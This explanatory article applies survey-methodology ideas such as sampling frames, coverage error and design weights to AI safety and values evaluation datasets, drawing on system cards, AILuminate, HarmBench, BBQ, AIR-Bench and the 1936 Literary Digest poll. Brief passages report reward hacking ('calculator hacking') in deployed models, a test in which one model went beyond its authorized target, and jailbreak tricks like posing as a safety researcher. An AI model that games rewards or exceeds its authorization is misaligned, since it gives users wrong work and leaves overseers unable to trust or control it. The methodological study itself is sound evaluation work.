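# Coverage error and inclusion routes in alignment evaluation datasets

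## The survey terms needed to read an evaluation score

An alignment evaluation dataset is a collection of prompts, questions, scenarios or human judgments that researchers use to score how safely an AI model behaves, or whose values its answers reflect. The score is usually a percentage. For example, a developer might report that a new model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts. That figure means little unless readers know which prompts were used. They could be everything people type into the product in a week, or a few hundred requests that specialists wrote to make the model fail. The same model could easily score 2% on the ordinary traffic and 40% on the hard requests. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for most of a century, because a poll also uses a small sample to represent a larger group. Their terms apply to evaluation scores with little change.

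Both kinds of number appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July. One set of scores comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and the company warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes the same warning about hard prompts.

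Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29, for Claude Opus 4.1. The rate covers only English requests that break the company's usage policy, each sent without any surrounding conversation. The 0.29-point margin does not indicate how the model would respond to the same requests in Spanish.

A safety dataset holds requests or situations that might lead a model to behave harmfully, and a grader decides whether the model's response was harmful. A values dataset holds people's own answers to questions about topics such as religion or free speech, or their judgments of which of two responses is better, and the evaluator compares the model with those people.

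Either kind depends on three selections. Someone selects the items from everything that could be asked, and someone selects the people who write the items or judge the answers. The evaluator also selects model responses, since a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, collected responses from four models, and used three other AI models instead of people as judges. A different choice of prompts, responses, or judges could have changed the result.

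### The terms, with a bus survey for comparison

Suppose a city council wants to know what residents think of the buses and can pay for a thousand phone calls. For comparison, to make the harassment forecast, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new last reply, and used an automatic grader to label the results.

An *item* is one unit of an evaluation dataset: a prompt, question, conversation or scenario that the evaluator gives to a model. On the council's questionnaire, an item is one question, such as whether the number 9 runs on time. In the forecast, it is one past conversation, up to the point where the new reply begins. This can confuse readers who know surveys, because a pollster writes the questions and samples the people, but a model evaluator very often samples the questions. Prompts then take the place of the residents in a poll.

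The *target population* is the full set of items or people the evaluator wants the score to describe. The council's target is every adult in the city. The forecast's target is the turns that users will exchange with GPT-5.6 Sol after its release.

The *frame* is the list, log or procedure from which one can actually draw a sample, since nobody can draw from next month's conversations or from a complete and current list of a city's adults. The council's frame is a telephone directory. OpenAI's is its log of GPT-5.5 conversations, which excludes conversations from users who do not let the company use their data for model improvement and conversations that mix text with images or other media. Examples of procedures include having a machine dial random numbers and giving ten contractors a brief to invent dangerous requests.

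*Coverage error* is error caused by a mismatch between the frame and the target population. For example, the directory's entries don't exactly match the city's residents, and logged conversations with the old model differ from the ones people will have with the new model. *Undercoverage* means that the frame is missing members of the target population, such as residents with no listed number or ChatGPT users who opted out. *Overcoverage* means that the frame has entries that are duplicated or don't belong, such as a dentist's office in the directory or the second copy of a prompt in a pool that an evaluator merged from several public collections.

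The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a member of the frame is selected for the sample. If the council draws 1,000 numbers by lot from 100,000, each number has a one in a hundred chance. OpenAI sampled uniformly from the conversations that remained after its exclusions, so each of those had the same inclusion probability.

A *probability sample* is one in which every frame member has a known inclusion probability above zero. These probabilities need not be equal. The council's lottery produces a probability sample, but a clerk surveying people at the bus station does not, because residents who never take the bus have no chance of being included and nobody knows the other residents' chances. The uniform draw from the log is a probability sample of that log. The hard conversations in the same system card are not a probability sample, because their inclusion depended on how badly earlier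 models had handled them.

The *design weight* of a sampled member is the number of frame members it represents, calculated as one divided by its inclusion probability. Each resident in the council's lottery represents a hundred numbers in the directory. Weights matter when inclusion probabilities differ. For example, an automatic system might flag 10,000 of the 1,010,000 conversations in a log as risky. A laboratory draws 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 others, and finds 38 harmful answers among the flagged ones and 2 among the rest. The harmful rate in the sample is 40 in 2,000, or 2%. But each flagged conversation in the sample represents 10 in the log and each of the others represents 1,000, so the harmful answers represent 2,380 conversations, and the estimated rate in the log is about 0.24%.

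*Nonresponse* is the absence of a usable outcome for a selected item or person, such as when a resident selected for a phone survey doesn't answer. In the AILuminate exercise, 36 prompts and four models should have produced 144 prompt–response pairs, but Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141.

A *filter* is a rule that removes items after someone has collected or drawn them. The council might throw out questionnaires that residents rushed through in under a minute. An evaluator might throw out prompts that all current models answer safely, because they no longer help distinguish between models. Removing those prompts is enough to raise the failure rate on the rest of the dataset.

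*Inclusion route* is a working term for the sequence of steps by which an item or person came to be in the dataset, which has no settled name in survey methodology. One resident might be listed in the directory, drawn in the lottery and reached on the third call. One prompt might be typed by a user whose privacy setting allowed its use, then drawn at random, flagged by a classifier and kept by a reviewer. Two prompts with identical wording can have different routes, and a reader who sees only the wording cannot tell which of them is evidence about ordinary use.

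Finally, a *generalization claim* is a statement, based on a score, about behavior on items or people outside the dataset. "Most residents want later buses" is a generalization claim if it is based on a thousand calls. So is the forecast of 8.6 in 100,000, because it concerns conversations that had not yet happened. "The new model failed on fewer of these 500 prompts than the old one" describes only the dataset, though readers often take it for a generalization claim. How much the frame matters depends on which kind of claim is made.

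### Ten million postcards

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly that had picked the winner of the five previous presidential elections, mailed postcard ballots to about ten million people. It took most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists. Nearly 2.4 million cards came back. The final report, reproduced on the history site History Matters, listed 1,293,669 votes for the Republican Alfred Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt, and described its figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Counting only votes for the two men, Roosevelt got 42.9% in the poll and 62.5% in the election, a miss of 19.6 percentage points. In a random sample of voters that large, chance would rarely have moved the result by even a tenth of a point.

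The sampling frame accounts for only part of the *Literary Digest* poll's error in 1936. Textbooks usually blame the frame because people with telephones and cars during the Depression were richer than other voters and so more Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and whom they had voted for. After reweighting the answers to match the known return rate and the known *Digest* result, Lusinchi estimated that the full mailing list favored Roosevelt by 56.6% to 43.4%. On that estimate, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for the other 13.7, because Landon's supporters were much more likely to return their ballots.

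The split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people's memories, half a year after the event, in a poll that filled quotas instead of drawing at random. Lusinchi also had no known vote to match for the people who had not returned their cards, and used the correction that fitted those who had. An earlier rough calculation by the political scientist Peverill Squire, from the same Gallup poll, attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In both analyses, the cards would have predicted the right winner if everyone had returned them. But the frame of ten million names would still have differed from the electorate by several points, and adding another ten million from the same directories would not have reduced that gap.

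The *Digest* had leaned the same way before. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* (Chance, Kerr and Palmer) compared the magazine's polls with the official returns and found that in 1928 it overestimated the Republican share in every state. Nobody had noticed because Herbert Hoover, the Republican, won by so much that the error did no visible harm. Evaluators can miss a similar error, because a lopsided set of prompts may rank two models correctly year after year. That record is not evidence that the failure rates it yields are close to the rates in use.

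The magazine could have partly corrected its error, because its poll also asked how people had voted in 1932. *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* (Lohr and Brick, 2017) showed that weighting the 1936 returns by those earlier votes would have given Roosevelt a majority in the electoral college. The estimates would still have been badly biased, because weighting can only change how much the people already in the data count. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to software for weighting survey data, gives the extreme case of a researcher who wants to learn about North America but surveys only the United States. Weighting would probably not make that sample represent Canada, however much else is known about the respondents.

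### Representation and measurement

Survey methodologists group these problems under *total survey error*, a framework that covers everything that can separate a published estimate from the truth. The framework has several versions. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) follows the one in a standard textbook by Robert Groves and colleagues, which distinguishes errors of representation from errors of measurement.

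Representation concerns how well the units that supplied the data reflect the target population. Groves and colleagues point out that coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample. Sampling error arises because the researcher selects only part of the frame. Some of it is chance, which a larger sample reduces, and some can be bias, if the procedure makes some members systematically less likely to be selected than others. Nonresponse error arises when some of the selected units provide no data. Finally, the researcher introduces adjustment error by reweighting the data to correct for the earlier errors.

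Measurement concerns whether the value recorded for each unit is correct. A respondent may misread the question or give the answer that sounds respectable, and a clerk may code the answer wrongly. In a model evaluation, the corresponding errors can come from the wording of the prompt or from the scoring, which is now often done by another AI model. The same division applies to data that don't come from surveys. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026), which covers population registers, counts a person as an error if the register omits them or lists them at the wrong address.

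From here on the subject is representation, but measurement error can also be large. For the 141 AILuminate responses, Messing calculated how much each part of the procedure contributed to the uncertainty of the average safety score, using a framework called *total evaluation error* after its survey counterpart. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges over particular responses for 16.7%, and differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%. These percentages are rough because there were only three judges and 36 prompts, though the judges' combined share stayed above two thirds whichever judge Messing left out. They are also specific to this benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the questions accounted for most of the variance.

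Messing also gives a modern example of the *Digest*'s false security. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, Messing computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the verdicts of one judge model under one wording. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because adding matches had narrowed the intervals without moving their centers. (Statisticians call that 78% the interval's "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage error.) Adding judges helps with this problem but doesn't make up for a missing kind of prompt. Messing acknowledges that a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech will give precise but incomplete estimates, and that total evaluation error cannot detect the omission.

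Sen and colleagues set a more useful precedent for coverage when they adapted total survey error to the traces people leave on online platforms, such as posts, likes and page views. The platform serves as the frame. A researcher can sometimes collect everything on it, which removes sampling error but leaves coverage error unchanged, because the platform's users are still not the public. Unlike survey answers, traces are unsolicited, and one person may leave thousands while another leaves none. Some accounts belong to organizations or automated programs. A company that evaluates a model on its own chat logs has much the same problem. Even if it has every conversation on its servers, a uniform sample will represent conversations rather than users, so a few heavy users can count for more than a great many occasional ones.

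## Stating which population and which claim the score is for

A sample of chat logs should represent conversations if the company wants to know how many harmful answers its model gives, and users if it wants to know how many people receive one. So the evaluator has to write down the target population and the quantity to estimate for it before collecting any items. Statisticians call that quantity the *estimand*, and the test score is an estimate of it.

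A usable description needs more than a list of topics. For jailbreaks, which are prompts reworked to get past a model's refusals, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask evaluators to specify what counts as a harmful response, how the harmful requests are distributed, and under what conditions the attacker works. The evaluator should also name the system tested. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put the same 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programmers' interface. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and the model often answered prompts in one setting that it had refused in another.

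Even the unit of counting can be unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. The rate per response is more useful because users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

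### Candidate populations

Ordinary user traffic is the natural population for measuring how often something goes wrong, but an evaluation has to state which traffic it covers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's forecasting method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They list their exclusions, which include temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and say that their rates best describe the remaining conversations.

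Attempts at misuse are a small part of traffic, and outsiders can't see most of them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The requests that a policy forbids are a different population, because a policy lists kinds of request but not how often people make them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by setting benchmark refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, beside each category's share of queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

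| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% |

If the four categories count equally, the model fails to refuse 10.4% of forbidden requests. If each category counts in proportion to its share of WildChat, the figure is 15.4%, because most of the forbidden requests there are sexual. Forbidden requests that the model fails to refuse make up about 1.1% of all queries. All three figures use the same refusal rates. The last two assume that real requests in a category are about as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, which can't be checked from the table.

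Values datasets involve a population of people and a population of questions, and the evaluator has to define both. Specifying only "the adults of Kenya" doesn't establish whether the score is for their views on abortion or on road tolls. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models can simulate human answers, includes two selections of questions. One takes every question from 20 datasets and pools all the participants who answered it. The other draws on five large surveys and keeps only questions on which demographic groups differ noticeably. An evaluator interested in moral disagreement would want something like the second selection. But a model could score badly on it and still predict the average adult's answers quite well on most questions, since it excludes the questions on which groups agree.

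### What each claim needs from selection

Suppose specialists write 500 prompts to make a model fail, and it fails on 40 of them. People might draw four kinds of conclusion from this result, with very different requirements for how the prompts were chosen.

One reproduced case is enough to show that a failure exists, whoever wrote the prompt and for whatever reason. Kaur puts this in terms of odds. If a testing procedure gives a false alarm only 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, because a model capable of it would usually pass too.

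Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that people conflate when they say "model A is safer than model B." "A failed on fewer of these prompts" is descriptive. "A would fail less often across the population" is inferential. "A is safer" is evaluative, and it also depends on whether the failure rate is a good indicator of safety. The two rates must measure the same thing. Otherwise, the comparison is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. For example, a jailbreak that works on 2% of tries will work at least once in 50 tries about 64% of the time, so it could score higher than a better jailbreak that got a single try.

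The choice of prompts must not favor either model. If models A and B each fail in one out of a thousand conversations, but in different ones, an evaluator who collects 500 of A's failures and replays those conversations on both models will see A fail in most of them and B in almost none.

Comparisons between models can be less sensitive to the choice of target population than the rates themselves, however. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored 15 models on the MMLU exam for three target populations. One weighted all subjects equally, one weighted them by their number of questions, and one gave double weight to science and mathematics. The models' ranking stayed the same even though their scores changed. Because all three targets used the same questions, this result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for kinds of question that the exam leaves out.

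*The failure rate in use is x.* Here the 500 prompts fail completely. Let *q* be the share of traffic that resembles them and *g* the failure rate on everything else. Then

rate in use = 0.08*q* + *g*(1 − *q*).

The test measures the 0.08 but not *q* or *g*. If one conversation in a thousand resembles the prompts (*q* = 0.001) and the model never fails elsewhere (*g* = 0), the failure rate in use is 8 per 100,000. If only one in 100,000 resembles them, the rate is 0.08 per 100,000. If the model also fails on one in a thousand ordinary conversations, the rate is about 100 per 100,000 in either case. If the same 500 prompts had been drawn at random from a month's traffic, 8% would have been a fair estimate of that month's failure rate.

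Some evaluators don't state which population and which claim their score is for. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures how often each model fails across 100 responses to each of 90 prompts, then multiplies that rate by the expected number of queries to estimate the number of incidents. This estimate is correct only if the average query is as likely to cause a failure as the average test prompt. The 9,000 responses per model make the failure rate on the test prompts precise, but they provide no evidence that other queries fail at the same rate.

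*The rate is below a ceiling.* Evaluators usually make this claim after a test finds no failures. Zero failures in 500 independent draws puts the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for the population the draws came from. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no ceiling on the rate in use without some assumption linking the test to use. The failures could all come from a kind of request that users make constantly but the test almost never includes.

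Setting a ceiling on the failure rate is less demanding than estimating the rate, because the prompts don't have to match the traffic if they are at least as likely to cause failures. Prompts written to break the model seem to meet this condition, but only for the failures their writers had in mind. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (doing what training happened to reward instead of what the user wanted) that was new in GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.4 it turned up in about 35 of every 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Finding no failures on requests for weapons or sexual content would not have set a ceiling on how often it happened. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

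### These items, or all items like them

Leaving users aside, the 500 prompts can represent two populations. The *finite population* is only these 500. The *conceptual population*, or superpopulation, is every prompt the specialists might have written under the same brief. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) trace the argument over whether to treat a population as fixed or as the product of a random process back to a statistical congress in Berlin in 1903.

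If the model always fails on the same 40 prompts and never on the other 460, its failure rate on the finite population is exactly 8%, with no margin of error, because the evaluator has tested every member. For the conceptual population, 8% is an estimate with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points either way, since another week of writing would have produced different prompts.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science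 questions. The two accuracies were close for each model, but the intervals around generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore read a true claim that one model beat another on the benchmark and still lack good evidence that it would do better on a new set of similar questions.

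The choice also affects whether to repeat questions or add new ones. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. Repeating the logic problems would reduce the uncertainty a good deal, but repeating the table problems would do little to improve the estimate of generalized accuracy, which mostly requires more questions. NIST recommends a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

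An evaluator can decide separately for each part of the procedure whether to treat it as a sample or as fixed. Messing treats prompts as a sample in order to describe all the prompts "that might have been drawn", but treats the judge models as fixed because evaluators usually pick judges on purpose. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) applies the distinction to benchmarks that store each model's answers. The evaluator can score the stored answers but cannot directly observe the model's value across the wider population.

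Generalized accuracy measures performance on items similar to the benchmark's own, not the failure rate in use. Results from a test made of English riddles generalize only to more English riddles. The usual interval also relies on the assumption that the items are a random sample of that wider set, which may not hold when specialists wrote them to order.

### Miniatures and arks

Evaluators often try to settle these questions by calling a dataset "representative". The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on that word in 1979 and 1980. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recount, they found six uses of it, one of which was simply to praise the data without giving any reason. Two of the others matter most here. A sample can be a *miniature* of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Or it can provide *coverage*, with at least some members of every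 relevant group in whatever proportion, as on Noah's Ark. (This sense is narrower than "coverage" in coverage error, which concerns the frame.)

Without weighting, one small sample can't give both a good estimate of the overall failure rate and a good picture of how the model handles rare requests. A sample of 500 queries drawn in proportion to the WildChat shares would contain about 30 requests for sexual content and four about violence, and most such samples would contain no self-harm request at all. It would be a reasonable basis for an overall failure rate but useless for learning how the model handles self-harm. A sample with 100 requests of each kind would show how the model handles each one, but its unweighted average would be a poor estimate of the overall rate. Encarnación and colleagues built this second kind of sample when they took 18 questions from each of 11 categories in one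 benchmark and 29 from each of seven in another. A plain average over such a sample treats every category as equally common. Design weights can correct this, but only if the evaluator knows the real shares.

"Representative" is also ambiguous in the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI introduced a set of conversations as both "more challenging" than its standard test and "representative of production data". Both descriptions can be true if the set only needs to contain the same kinds of conversations as production data. If it must also match their proportions, both can be true only if the standard test was easier than ordinary use.

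### Stress tests and missing lists

People who design stress tests choose unrepresentative prompts deliberately, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost never show up in a sample of traffic, so they may feel that all this misses the point of their work. Williams and colleagues prefer simulated traffic for estimating frequencies but still call stress tests crucial for rare and severe failures. A stress test is enough to support a claim that a failure exists.

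A set of prompts that doesn't represent ordinary traffic must still represent some population for its percentages to matter. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Both were far from the queries, which is not a flaw in an attack benchmark. But they were about as far from each other as from the queries, so they are unlikely to both be representative samples of the same population of attacks.

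Stress tests also predicted poorly whether a problem would become more or less common in use. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of forbidden content whose frequency in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Scores on OpenAI's hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while replayed ordinary traffic predicted it 92% of the time. This is one company's test of its own method on a few releases, but the result has a plausible explanation. OpenAI had picked the hard prompts because earlier models failed on them, which makes those models look worse than they were.

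The remedy is to keep the claim as narrow as the test. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra when it describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests and "in higher-risk scenarios". In the launch announcement, OpenAI makes the broader claim that customers can delegate tasks with greater confidence. As one piece of evidence, it cites a purpose-built test in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The difference is large, but the test doesn't measure how often either model does this in actual use, and Sol ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

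Nobody can list every possible prompt, but frames and inclusion probabilities can still apply. For ordinary traffic, the log is a list. Elsewhere, a population can be defined without one. Chouldechova and colleagues define theirs as a probability distribution over harmful requests, and an average over a distribution makes sense even if there are infinitely many possible requests. Pollsters who dial random numbers also work without a list of residents.

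The objection does carry weight when the target is vague. "Every request the policy forbids" has no average failure rate until someone decides how much each kind of request should count, and facts about language can't determine those weights. Defining a distribution also doesn't make it possible to sample from it. An evaluator can define the target as the requests that fraudsters will make next year, but nobody can sample those requests today, so the inclusion probabilities are unknown regardless of the formula used for the margin of error. The evaluator then has to argue that the test items resemble the target, and outsiders can judge that argument only if the evaluator has described both the target and where the items came from.

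## Building the pool of candidate items

An evaluator who has no log of real conversations to draw from usually writes the items, pays someone to write them, copies them from older datasets or has a language model generate them. The resulting pool is the sampling frame, so items left out of it cannot end up in the dataset, however carefully someone samples later.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, for which three hired suppliers wrote prompts on 12 hazards. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from this pool, a practice set for developers and a confidential one for grading. Random drawing makes either set good evidence about the suppliers' prompts, but it can't make those prompts match the dangerous requests people actually make. How well they match depends on what MLCommons ordered and what the suppliers thought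 of.

### What a gap does to the score

Survey methodologists calculate the error from a gap in the frame as follows:

bias of the frame mean = share missing × (mean of covered − mean of missing).

In a safety test, each mean is a failure rate. The true rate is the average of the failure rates in the covered and missing parts, weighted by the size of each part. Subtracting the true rate from the covered rate gives the formula.

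Suppose 35% of requests to a chatbot are in languages other than English, and the model fails on 2% of English requests and 6% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 6% = 3.4%. An English-only frame gives an estimate of 2%, so the bias is 0.35 × (2 − 6) = −1.4 percentage points. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this bias. With 100,000 English prompts, the margin of error would be less than 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be 1.4 points too low.

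The same gap can reverse a comparison between models. If a second model fails on 2.5% of English requests and 3% of non-English requests, its true failure rate is about 2.7%. It is safer than the first model, but the English-only test ranks it lower.

The bias depends on both factors in the formula. If the model failed equally often in every language, leaving out 35% of use would not bias the estimate. When failures are rare, even a small gap in coverage can cause a large relative error. Suppose a frame misses only 1% of requests, but the model fails on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The failure rate estimated from the frame is then 0.1%, while the true rate is about 0.2%.

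Evaluators can often find out how large the missing part is, but the frame contains no data on how the model behaves there. They can still calculate how high the failure rate there would have to be to change the conclusion. In the first example, a company that needs a true rate below 5% meets that target as long as the model fails on fewer than about 10.6% of requests in other languages. A small test in a few of those languages could show whether the rate is likely to be that low. The formula also assumes that the English prompts in the pool cause failures as often as English requests in use, which is doubtful if someone wrote the prompts for a test.

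Most sampling frames are English-only. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English. They started from datasets they knew, asked for suggestions on social media and followed references, so they may have missed some in other languages. Wang (2026) found a similar share in a much larger survey, *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, which used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks of any kind. The model identified only English in 82.5% of the papers from January to August 2026.

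Translation closes only part of this gap. A translated prompt tests whether the model behaves safely in Hindi, but only for a request that an English-speaking writer thought of.

### Writers, crowds and older datasets

About half of the datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. In *HarmBench*, a well-known example, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe how several of them wrote 510 harmful tasks (400 text-only and 110 with an image) that most reasonable people wouldn't want a public model to carry out. A pool like this can't contain a request that none of the writers knew enough to think of. Machine-learning researchers may know a lot about hacking but very little about how abusive partners track their victims' phones.

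Contractors bring in more writers, but those writers follow a brief. MLCommons asked for prompts representing two types of user: one who asks directly for something dangerous, and one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The brief left out skilled attackers who revise their prompts after each answer, and every test consists of one prompt and one response. A grade of "Excellent" therefore doesn't cover a user who works toward a dangerous answer over ten messages. MLCommons also had 15 volunteers check 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, which can catch unrealistic prompts but can't identify realistic ones missing from the pool.

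Crowdsourcing widens the group of contributors further. For a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers talked to a model and tried to make it misbehave. The organizers of public contests such as Gandalf and HackAPrompt have collected entrants' prompts. Röttger and colleagues found far fewer crowdsourced datasets than author-written ones.

Participants' attacks depend on the model they are given and the rules of the exercise. If the model complies with a blunt request, they have no reason to invent a subtle one, so the pool may lack attacks that would work on later, more resistant models. Players of Gandalf try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, so their prompts are of little use for testing how a model responds to someone who is suicidal. People who seriously intend to do harm are also unlikely to demonstrate their methods to a researcher.

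Many evaluators avoid this work by reusing older items. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 43 safety datasets from 2023 reused existing data, compared with 34 of the 59 from 2024. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, pools about 43,000 prompts from seven public sources, including HarmBench. A merged pool covers a kind of request if any of its sources does, so merging helps when the sources have different gaps. It can't fill a gap they all share, such as a kind of misuse that appeared after they were finished. Merging can also create new gaps when prompts are filtered out. *Chain of Risk* removed all non-English prompts, along with very short and very long ones.

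*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gaps that remain after merging datasets by checking three safety benchmarks against 45 categories of risk from government regulations and company policies. HarmBench addresses 12 of them. HEx-PHI, which draws on the policies of OpenAI and Meta, addresses 23. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older datasets, addresses 32. None addresses automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, or sexual images made without consent.

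Zeng and colleagues built their own benchmark from the same list of categories, so the comparison favors it. A benchmark may also contain a relevant prompt under another heading. But even if the count is off by a few, merging eight datasets left many of the categories empty.

### Templates, models and lists

A template is a sentence or short scene with blanks, and filling them in every allowed way produces many items. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 325 templates to produce 58,492 questions that test for social bias. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old host a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Some versions include a sentence that settles the question. In the others, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype.

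Parrish and colleagues wrote a BBQ template only if a source documented the bias, such as a research article, a news story, a Wikipedia page or a personal blog. They took most of their categories from the groups that US employment law protects. A stereotype can't enter BBQ if nobody has written about it or if it exists only outside the United States. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) fills one such gap by applying the same format to Bangladesh. But every BBQ item is a multiple-choice question about people from different groups, so the format can't show whether a model gives worse career advice to one group than to another.

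Templates also affect how much each topic counts. Parrish and colleagues wrote 25 templates each for religion and social class, but the blanks can be filled in many more ways for class. The templates yielded 1,200 items on religion and 6,864 on class, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024). In a plain average over all the items, class therefore counts almost six times as much as religion, regardless of how common or harmful either bias is. *BanglaBBQ* avoids this problem because each template produces exactly eight items in a given version.

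Language models can write items much faster than people. For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus draft prompts for each of 314 narrow risk categories, and human experts usually edited each prompt two or three times. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts in unusual dialects or added appeals to authority, which brought the total to 5,694. A request can't enter a pool like this if the generating model refuses to write it, or if the model never comes up with it and no editor adds it.

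The dialect prompts show how this can go wrong. The blog post *On Air-Bench 2024* points out that the reviewers had backgrounds in AI safety and policy and were not chosen as speakers of the dialects. It quotes a prompt about stealing passwords that ends, for no apparent reason, with "Sydney's where it's at!" It also argues that real speakers don't mark every dropped letter with an apostrophe. The post concedes that the prompts may still test whether odd wording gets past a model's refusals. It doesn't measure failure rates, so it can't show how far the AIR-Bench score is off for real speakers of these dialects, but it gives a good reason not to treat the score as evidence about them.

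Reviewing generated prompts more carefully wouldn't solve the problem of missing ones. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), another model-written dataset, four people rated the finished prompts, and on average they thought 92.8% sounded human. This suggests that most prompts in the dataset are realistic, but it doesn't show whether the model left out kinds of prompt that people write.

Evaluators often use a list of hazards, company policies or laws to decide which items to write or generate. HarmBench used GPT-4's summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide. AIR-Bench draws on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. With a list, it is easier to check that every named hazard has a prompt than it would be from memory. But a list can't include a hazard that nobody had named when the policies were written, such as the "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1.

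A list can also distort proportions. Zeng and colleagues aimed for 5 to 10 basic prompts in each of the 314 categories, so the weight of a hazard depends on how finely the list divides it. Hate speech gets more prompts because the list has separate categories for age, gender, occupation and so on. AILuminate gives every hazard 1,000 prompts in each set, so indiscriminate weapons count as much as bad financial advice.

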